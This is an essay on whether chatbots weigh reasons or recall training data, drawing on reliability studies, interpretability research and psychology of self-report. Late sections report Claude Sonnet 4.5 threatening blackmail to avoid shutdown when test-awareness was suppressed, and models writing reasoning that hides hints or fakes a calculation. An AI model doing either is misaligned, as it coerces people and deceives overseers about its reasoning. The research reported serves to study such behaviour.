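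The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. On the 923 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models got over 90% right when that rating was high or low. When it was medium, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the sites unreliable. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

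Loru and colleagues then took the homepage away and gave the models only the web address. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of success. Imagine a list with 100 unreliable sites. A model labels 60 sites unreliable, and 54 of those really are. Its precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, is 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90. Its recall, the share of the unreliable sites that it catches, is 54 ÷ 100 = 0.54. (This statistical "recall" has nothing to do with memory.) F1 is their harmonic mean:

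F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.54 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.68

A perfect model scores 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by making only a few very safe accusations.

Gemini scored 0.86 with the full page and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. So the models could do most of the task without reading anything on the site. But the differences are a little larger than they look, because NewsGuard had rated 48% of the sites unreliable, and a program that labeled every site unreliable would already have an F1 of about 0.65 for that label.

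Loru and colleagues ask whether the models were evaluating the material they were given or retrieving associations from training. We can't tell which from the scores, even for GPT. Two runs can have nearly the same F1 and get different sites wrong, so a model may have used the page when it had one and relied on memory when it didn't. An address can also contain clues, such as a partisan slogan. Many people could also say whether the BBC is reliable without opening its homepage, because they have followed it for years.

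Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the open web, so a model that had trained on those pages could have been repeating the ratings the researchers were testing it against. If it had instead trained on hundreds of a rated site's articles and other people's corrections of them, its answer would rest on something closer to knowledge of the site. Without the training data, the researchers could not tell which of these had happened.

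### The comparison with people

In the second part of the study, 50 Italian speakers each rated six news sites from a set of 31. They picked five of six criteria and ranked them. Then they looked at each site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and said whether it was reliable. Several copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps. One copy chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five assessed one criterion each, and the last gave the verdict.

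The model and nearly all the people ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while people often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and the quality of the writing. The model identified all the unreliable sites but rejected too many of the others, including about 80% of those the people had rated reliable. The people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

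The last result is a problem for using agreement with experts as a sign of judgement. The participants read the pages and scored them against criteria they had chosen, which looks a lot like weighing, yet they did about as well as chance. The whole session took only 15 to 20 minutes, and none was a professional fact-checker. Still, success alone is a poor measure of how a person or model reached a verdict if a person can weigh the evidence and get the answer wrong while a model can get it right from an address.

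In the preprint, Loru and colleagues concluded that lexical associations and statistical patterns "replace contextual reasoning" in the models. In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they wrote more cautiously that such associations "could influence evaluations" in ways that differ from contextual reasoning. Their evidence supports only the second wording, because they compared outputs and stated criteria and did not examine the processing inside the models. Even the keywords are doubtful evidence of the models' reasons, because the researchers prompted the models to give the rating before the keywords.

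The six models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and the prompt did not have them work through the question before giving a rating, as many current models do. The study shows how a model can appear to assess a source it has not looked at, but its numbers should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

### How much is one good verdict worth?

A made-up calculation shows how much hidden data matters. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the chatbot answers questions like hers by weighing reasons, and a 0.70 chance that it relies on recall. If it weighs reasons, it gives good advice 90% of the time. If it relies on recall, it gives good advice 90% of the time when the case was in its training data, and 30% of the time when the case was not and it has to fall back on a loosely similar verdict.

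The chatbot then gives good advice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advice came from weighing is now

*P*(weighing | good advice) = 0.30 × 0.9 ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × *r*)

where *r* is the chance that recall would have succeeded. If the teacher knows that the case was in the data, *r* is 0.9 and the answer is 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 0.30. She has learned nothing, because recall would have done just as well. If she knows that the case was not in the data, *r* is 0.3 and the probability rises to 0.27 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.56. If the data is secret and she thinks the odds are even, *r* is 0.6 and she ends up at 0.27 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.39.

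That last figure is below 0.43, the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.56, because good advice is a sign that the case was in the data. After seeing good advice, the teacher should raise the estimated probability that the case was in the data from 0.50 to about 0.65.

In this example, secrecy weakens the evidence, but the teacher still moves from 0.30 to 0.39. Disclosure might not help the model's reputation, because if the company published its data and the forum thread turned up in it, the teacher would have to go back to 0.30.

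If the chatbot gave good advice on three unrelated cases that were certainly not in its data, the probability of weighing would rise to about 0.92. Even three hundred successes on cases that were in the data would leave it at 0.30. The cases must be unrelated because three versions of the hospital story would count for little more than one.

The calculation also treats recall and weighing as always separate. A judge who decides a case by comparing it with earlier ones uses remembered verdicts, but she is still judging when she considers which differences matter. A model that drew on the forum thread might do the same if it accounted for the fact that this teacher's handbook was stricter. Recall would count against judgement only if the model repeated the old verdict whatever the details of the new case.

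### Cases that the model had not read

One reply to the evidential claim is to trace answers back to the training text. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. They estimated how much each document had influenced a given answer, roughly by calculating how the model's probabilities would have changed if the document had counted slightly more in training.

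For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually did not, and tended instead to show how to solve problems of that kind, with a formula or a piece of code. The same documents also influenced the answers to many questions. This is evidence that the models had learned a method and were not looking up results. The problems were easy, though, and the sample was a small part of the training data, so a document with the answer could have been elsewhere in the data. The finding also may not extend to a question about a late essay, which has no formula for answering it.

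Testers can get around the secrecy by using material that is newer than a model's training data. Naman Jain and colleagues built *LiveCodeBench* (2024) from programming-contest problems with known publication dates. On problems from one contest site, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on those published since September 2023, around when DeepSeek released the models, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems. The scores of OpenAI's models at the time varied less with the month a problem was published. So the method can show whether a model depends on recall.

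The most useful fact for this purpose in OpenAI's European summary is that OpenAI finished collecting GPT-6 Astra's training data by 6 August 2026, so the data cannot include a dispute that first arose in October. A tester using such a dispute would have to turn off web search, and could not rely on the date for later versions of the model.

A case with a new date can still be of a familiar kind, however, since an essay that was late in October is much like the thousands that were late before it. A better test would combine considerations that people rarely have to weigh together. For example, the student might have submitted on time from her father's hospital room but uploaded the wrong file, and noticed only when the teacher published the class's marks. The tester could ask experienced teachers separately for their verdicts and reasons, then compare their reasons with the model's. Since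 teachers disagree about such cases, the tester would learn more from whether the model's reasons addressed the awkward details than from whether its verdict matched the majority's.

### Answers that nobody could have copied

The clearest evidence that models do more than recall comes from mathematics. If a problem was open, no training document can have contained a correct proof.

One such problem was the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. It concerns linear operators, which are rules that move vectors while respecting addition and scaling. Every linear operator on a space with complex coordinates and finitely many dimensions (at least two) maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the two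 trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by giving an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

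The model had plenty of earlier work to build on. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces in other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, and their papers are well known. But in 2023 Enflo posted an argument that the answer for Hilbert space was yes, so a model that repeated the latest expert opinion could have got the answer wrong. The model might have guessed "no", since there were only two possible answers, but it could not have produced five pages of valid proof by guessing.

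This refutes the general argument that a language model can get something right only if some person got it right first. We can know that without seeing the training data. A teacher who started at 0.30 partly because she believed that argument should now start higher.

How much higher is less clear, because the proof differs from her question in important ways. A mathematical proof is right or wrong under fixed rules, and a program can check it line by line, just as Weizenbaum's tournament judge only has to see whether a move was legal. But when someone is looking for a proof, the rules of logic determine only which steps are allowed, not which are worth taking, and mathematicians often call the ability to choose well among them judgement. By the definition used so far, a model that gave up a construction because it was getting too complicated might be exercising judgement.

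The model might also have tried a vast number of constructions and kept the one that worked. This is possible in mathematics because proofs can be checked, both while a model searches for one and during training, when developers can reward proofs that pass. No program can check whether accepting a late essay is fair, so for questions like this developers rely much more on what graders like. A model could therefore become very good at mathematics while learning mostly to give answers that please people about late essays. Success in mathematics shows that a model can go beyond its sources, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will give the right weight to a parent's illness when deciding whether to accept a late essay.

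### Where people got their views

People can't list everything that shaped their views either. The teacher thinks that illness in the family excuses a late essay. She may have got this view from her mother, a kind teacher of her own, a novel or the staff handbook, and she has probably forgotten most of its sources. If not knowing where a view came from were enough to show that the chatbot didn't judge, it would also show that the teacher didn't.

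The comparison with the teacher has limits. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in sixty years. GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as much. The model is therefore far more likely than the teacher to have been trained on someone's verdict on a nearly identical case. This makes recall a serious rival explanation for the model's advice, more so than for the teacher's. That difference would remain even if OpenAI published all the training data, because it comes from how much each has read.

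In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about the origins of his own views. As a student at Oxford, he came to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

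Philosophers now discuss such cases as irrelevant influences on belief. Roger White argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that learning about such an influence often gives people no reason for doubt beyond the familiar problem that intelligent people disagree. Miriam Schoenfield, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), holds that the same evidence can sometimes reasonably support more than one view. If so, Cohen could admit that Harvard would have changed his mind and still reasonably keep his belief. Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that the discovery matters only if it gives someone good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Someone who learns that their belief came from a hypnotist has such a reason, but someone who learns that it came from a good textbook does not.

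Vavova's test works well for models. Everything a chatbot produces depends on its training text, so that dependence alone is no reason to distrust its advice. The teacher would have a reason if the text about late essays came mostly from students complaining about strict teachers. Because the training data is secret, she cannot find out whether it did. She should therefore be less confident in the advice than she would be if she knew the source was good, but she has not discovered a flaw.

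Cohen worried about whether his belief was justified, but he did not doubt that he had thought about the arguments. He had read Quine, considered the objections and sided with Oxford, and his education had helped to determine how strong each argument seemed to him. Where he got his standards is a separate question from whether he applied them to the arguments in front of him. The same is true of the chatbot. Even if the teacher had a complete list of its training data, with the forum thread marked, she would still have to find out whether it had taken account of her student's case.

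## What has been learned by tracing the processing inside models?

The obvious way to find out whether a chatbot took account of the father's illness is to examine the computation that produced its advice. When ChatGPT appeared, it was nearly true that nobody could learn anything this way, as the evidential claim requires. Since then, interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it, have traced parts of the computation behind some answers. In a number of cases, they changed an intermediate step and the answer changed too.

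### Why a complete record explains so little

A fairly small model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications for each token, or about 2.4 trillion for an answer of 300 tokens. Someone who read one multiplication a second would need 76,000 years to read them all. A computer could search a record of them much faster, but someone would have to tell it what to search for, since no line of the record is labelled "hospital".

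Investigators can look at larger units instead, such as neurons, where much of a model's processing happens. A neuron here is a number that the program computes from many other numbers, and it is high for some inputs and low for others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to follow than a neuron that was high only when the text mentioned illness. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

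### Drawing a graph of one answer

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They first trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, their companion paper on methods, calls the result a "replacement model". It has 30 million features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and a feature often responds to one recognisable thing. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

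They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3, gives the formula

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active the source feature is and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. Here is an invented example for the late essay. A "parent in hospital" feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 adds 1.2 to a "good cause" feature. A "no evidence supplied" feature with an activity of 1 and a connection of −0.5 takes away 0.5, which leaves 0.7. Doing this for every pair of active features produces a graph that leads from the words of the question to the next token of the answer. The researchers delete the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.

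The graph describes the imitation, which is not exact, so Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" for the difference between the two networks. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what each position takes from earlier ones, without explaining them. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by suppressing a group of features while the model processes the question and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They settle the labels and groups before they see the results. They give most weight to changes in the final output, because some of the predicted effects on other features follow automatically from the way they intervene.

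### Capitals, rhymes and sums

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it could have done by first identifying the state as Texas or by repeating a sentence that mentioned both cities. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to raise the score for "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Nobody could have confirmed the Texas step by reading the original question and answer, because neither mentions Texas.

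The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model used this shortcut and the two-step route at the same time, so it would be wrong to say that it only worked out the answer or only recalled it.

In another test, the model wrote a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" and the words leading up to it changed to fit. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the method failed to detect the plan.

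The rhyme shows that the computation behind one token can depend on a word that comes several tokens later. So producing one token at a time doesn't rule out working towards something, though people often argue that it does.

The best-known case is the sum 36 + 59. One path through the graph estimated the total at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply did not match the graph. It described using the method taught in schools, of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

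Lindsey and colleagues suggest a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards correct totals, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, so its explanation need not match its method. The same could be true of the late essay. If the teacher asks why she should accept the essay, the chatbot may cite the father's illness because a thoughtful person would, whether or not the illness influenced its advice.

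Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graph covers only a small part of what the model did.

### Newer models and other laboratories

In July 2026 the same group at Anthropic reported results on larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They used a less resource-intensive tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand sample texts. Applied to the model's state at one point, it gives a ranked list of words. For a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider". When the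 researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They did the same with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Replacing the intermediate concept (such as "spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer (such as "8"). If the "spider" pattern simply contained a bit of "8", both replacements should take effect at the same depth.

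Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He describes this in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. For some of his prompts, replacing the answer worked about as well as replacing the intermediate step, as the sceptic would expect. He is still persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and to give false positives, partly because it can identify only concepts that have a single token.

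Two of the 2025 findings are therefore stronger now. Two-step recall has support from a second method, several newer models and a second laboratory. Gurnee and colleagues found another planned rhyme. When they replaced "fight" with "light" at the start of a line, its ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". They also extended the work on arithmetic. As Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, at successively deeper layers.

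Working with attribution graphs is also becoming less laborious. In 2025 a trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that labels and groups the features automatically. Its developers tested it on only one model and 15 reference graphs, and it ignores where in the text each feature is active. Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns in July 2025, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the company's research announcements. A week later the company published a small example of how the imitation network can go wrong.

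### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their working before they answer. If that working reliably showed what influenced the answer, the teacher could read it and would not need a graph.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer by adding a cue that should not matter. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Later experiments put a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and that the models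 disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

The same paper gives figures from a companion study by Young, who tested 12 models with public weights and six kinds of hint. The hint came up in 87.5% of the working texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young counted keywords, however, which doesn't show whether the hint was given as the reason for the answer. Final answers also tend to be shorter than the working, so they have less room to mention a hint.

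Lindsey and colleagues traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute that cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When they suggested a different answer, the model's steps changed to reach that one. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change its answer. The written working looked equally honest in both problems. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) turns this idea into a general method, which draws a graph for selected sentences of the working to find those that do not match the processing.

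*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers edited the written reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half probably did not affect it. The review also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models disclosed hints much more often than ordinary models did. That comparison covered only hints about what the user believed, on one multiple-choice test.

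The steps a model writes out can contribute to its answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 school mathematics problems while suppressing the patterns that their lens reads. The model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could write down what it would otherwise have held internally. So if the chatbot's written steps compare the illness with the deadline, that is evidence that it weighed the two, and the evidence is stronger if deleting the comparison changes the advice. But the steps could still leave out something else that affected the advice, such as the teacher's sympathetic tone.

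### Can a model report its own states?

The sum shows that a model's account of its own processing can be false, but it doesn't show that all such accounts are false. To test them, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model, and one way to know is to insert something into its processing themselves.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can detect changes to their internal activity. He recorded the activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the most effective settings. Lindsey calls this a limited, functional form of introspective awareness and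 says it is unclear how far it extends to ordinary conditions.

Injecting "bread" might just make the model more likely to say "bread", so a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), counts an answer only if the model says that it detects a thought before or while naming the concept. If the model denies detecting anything and then names the right word, the answer fails.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how much a model's responses reveal about a concept injected earlier in the conversation. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and tried to identify it from the responses. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. They recovered up to 1.66 bits, or 52%, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three concepts. The model showed much less of this ability until they changed the prompt. Injection had less effect on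 answers to control questions unrelated to introspection, so the model was not simply saying yes to everything.

Gurnee and colleagues found a reason models can report some states and not others. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its representation of that item for that of another item. They split each representation into the part that their lens reads, which made up only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

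The model also uses information that it does not represent in this reportable form. When it continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the model's answer. The model may similarly be unable to report how it adds two-digit numbers. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition case with choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make.

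A model might correctly report that an injected concept such as "hospital" was active and still be wrong about whether it affected the advice, so even a perfect report of the concept would not answer the teacher's question.

### What a trace of weighing would look like

Some critics would dismiss any trace as mere arithmetic. Others need a standard for telling whether a model weighs considerations or matches surface cues. If the model weighed the considerations in the late essay case, the trace should contain features for those that matter, such as the illness, the length of the delay, the "good cause" rule and fairness to other students, and changing those features should change the advice. The advice should stay the same when irrelevant wording is changed or the question is translated into French.

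A model that followed a crude rule could pass these tests. If it advised accepting every late essay whose author had a relative in hospital, it would have a feature for the relative's illness, its advice would change with that feature, and it would give the same advice in French. But when considerations are weighed, the effect of each depends on the others. The illness should count for less if the essay was two months late, and for little if the handbook allowed no exceptions. A tester could check for this by strengthening the model's "delay" feature step by step and seeing when the illness was no longer enough for the model to advise accepting the essay.

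The closest published case comes from medicine. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, abnormal liver tests and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. When they asked which one other symptom to ask about, the model answered visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

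This looks quite like weighing, because several findings with different strengths supported one diagnosis over another. But the researchers suppressed the diagnosis and not the separate symptoms, so the only evidence of how much blood pressure mattered is the graph, which no intervention checked. The case was also a standard one, and a model could have learned the whole pattern from textbooks. In a less clear case, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model sensibly asked about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing the possible diagnoses.

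The best evidence that the processing does not depend on wording comes from a much simpler task. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. They did not test the medical case in this way, and they note that other researchers have found language models' medical answers to be sensitive to the format of the question.

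Gurnee and colleagues traced a simple choice. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, then told it that the last result had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words like "repeat" after "happy" and words like "switch" after "sad". Exchanging the internal patterns for these words reversed the model's choice. The model's assessment of what to do therefore caused its answer, but the choice involved only one consideration, so the model had nothing to weigh against it.

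The test in this research that comes closest to a moral decision had a less encouraging result. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model was reading the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model sometimes threatened blackmail when the researchers suppressed such patterns, but never did without this intervention. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which have nothing to do with whether blackmail is wrong. Nanda warns that such experiments are less reliable, because suppressing the patterns also affects whether the model writes that it is being tested, which can change what it does next.

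None of these researchers traced a question like the one about the late essay, where considerations conflict and no textbook has the answer. Such a question would be much harder to trace, because a graph explains only one token and a current model may write thousands before it gives advice. The lens is quicker, but it captures less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, and it shows that concepts are present without showing how they relate. It might list "hospital" and "late" whether the model was treating the illness as an excuse for the delay or only repeating the facts.

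It is also unclear whether the advice would pass through the part of the model that the lens reads. When that part was heavily suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on two-step questions, but it answered multiple-choice questions and told positive reviews from negative ones about as well as before. The model might produce a quick "yes" to the teacher with processing more like what it uses to sort reviews, but use different processing for a long answer that compares the illness with the rule. Researchers could test this by suppressing the same part while the model gives each kind of answer.

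## Is human judgement any easier to trace?

Nobody has traced a teacher's verdict on a late essay through her brain either. An engineer can record and rerun everything a language model does, but no instrument records every signal between a person's brain cells, and nobody can rerun the teacher's decision without the thought of the hospital. She can only ask herself why she accepted the essay, and psychologists have found that people's answers to such questions are sometimes wrong.

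Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compared human and machine decisions to answer critics of software that helps officials decide on loans and parole. They think the critics expect more of machines than people can offer. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

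Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the kind of explanation that people give each other. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends are satisfied to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, and they don't ask about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". An insurer's program could similarly tell a driver which facts about her counted most, or that she would have paid less if she had driven less at night.

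Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out like this:

1. Opaque AI systems that make decisions are at least as transparent as people who make them.
2. If so, it is a mistake to complain that these systems should be more transparent.
3. So the complaint is a mistake.

The conclusion is about how much transparency to demand. An argument about judgement itself would have to go differently:

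1. Nobody can follow how people reach some of their verdicts.
2. If being impossible to follow made an answer computed and not judged, none of those verdicts would be judgements.
3. Some of them are judgements.
4. So an answer can be a judgement even if nobody can follow how it came about.

This version needs less evidence than the original. It requires only that some untraceable human verdicts are judgements, not that people are as opaque as machines, which would be hard to measure. A critic could reject the third premise and say that people who can't trace a verdict have only reacted. That may be true of a loan officer who decides against an applicant because of their clothes. But nobody can yet trace any verdict through the brain from start to finish, so a critic who applied this standard strictly would have to say that nobody has ever judged anything.

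The argument therefore works well against the constitutive claim, though it doesn't show that chatbots judge. It is weaker against the evidential claim, because we might have good grounds for thinking that people weigh reasons but not for thinking that chatbots do. The most obvious ground is that people can tell us their reasons. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people overrate this advantage. They think algorithms worry us more than judges or doctors do because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide.

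### Mistaken reasons

The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In a similar test with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the right.

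In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later, when given a category, named the first example that came to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

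Students in a third experiment got cause and effect the wrong way round. They watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either friendly or cold. Those who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. But these traits were essentially the same in both versions, and his coldness had made them seem irritating.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give such reasons are applying a general theory about what usually causes what, rather than consulting a record of what happened in their minds. They cite an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students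 who had not read it predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. Since people's accounts of their own reactions matched what others guessed, those accounts may be guesses too. The language model's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was mistaken in a similar way.

These experiments were not a fair sample of everyday decisions. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also say that people will correctly report an influence that is both noticeable and a plausible cause. A father's stay in hospital is both, so the teacher is more likely to be right about whether that mattered than about whether being last in the pile affected the essay's mark.

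*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics misread the stocking experiment by confusing the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and thought the last pair had the finest knit, without knowing that its position made it seem finer. She would still have weighed the quality of the stockings, though with a bias. If she made up the comparison after choosing, the objection doesn't apply. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, since it recorded only which pair people chose and what they said about it.

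### Defending the wrong choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times in each session, he used a conjuror's trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

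Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to 26% at most. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the reasons given for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for the rest. Some people named a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other woman. But some gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn.

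The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not that the reasons they give for their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues say only that "a radical reading" of their results would suggest this.

Choosing a face also takes little thought. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026) reports that when researchers reversed participants' answers to moral and political questions, the participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Wu's own experiment tested people's preferences between chatbot answers, which developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices, but 200 times the page showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet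 Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

### When people know how they chose

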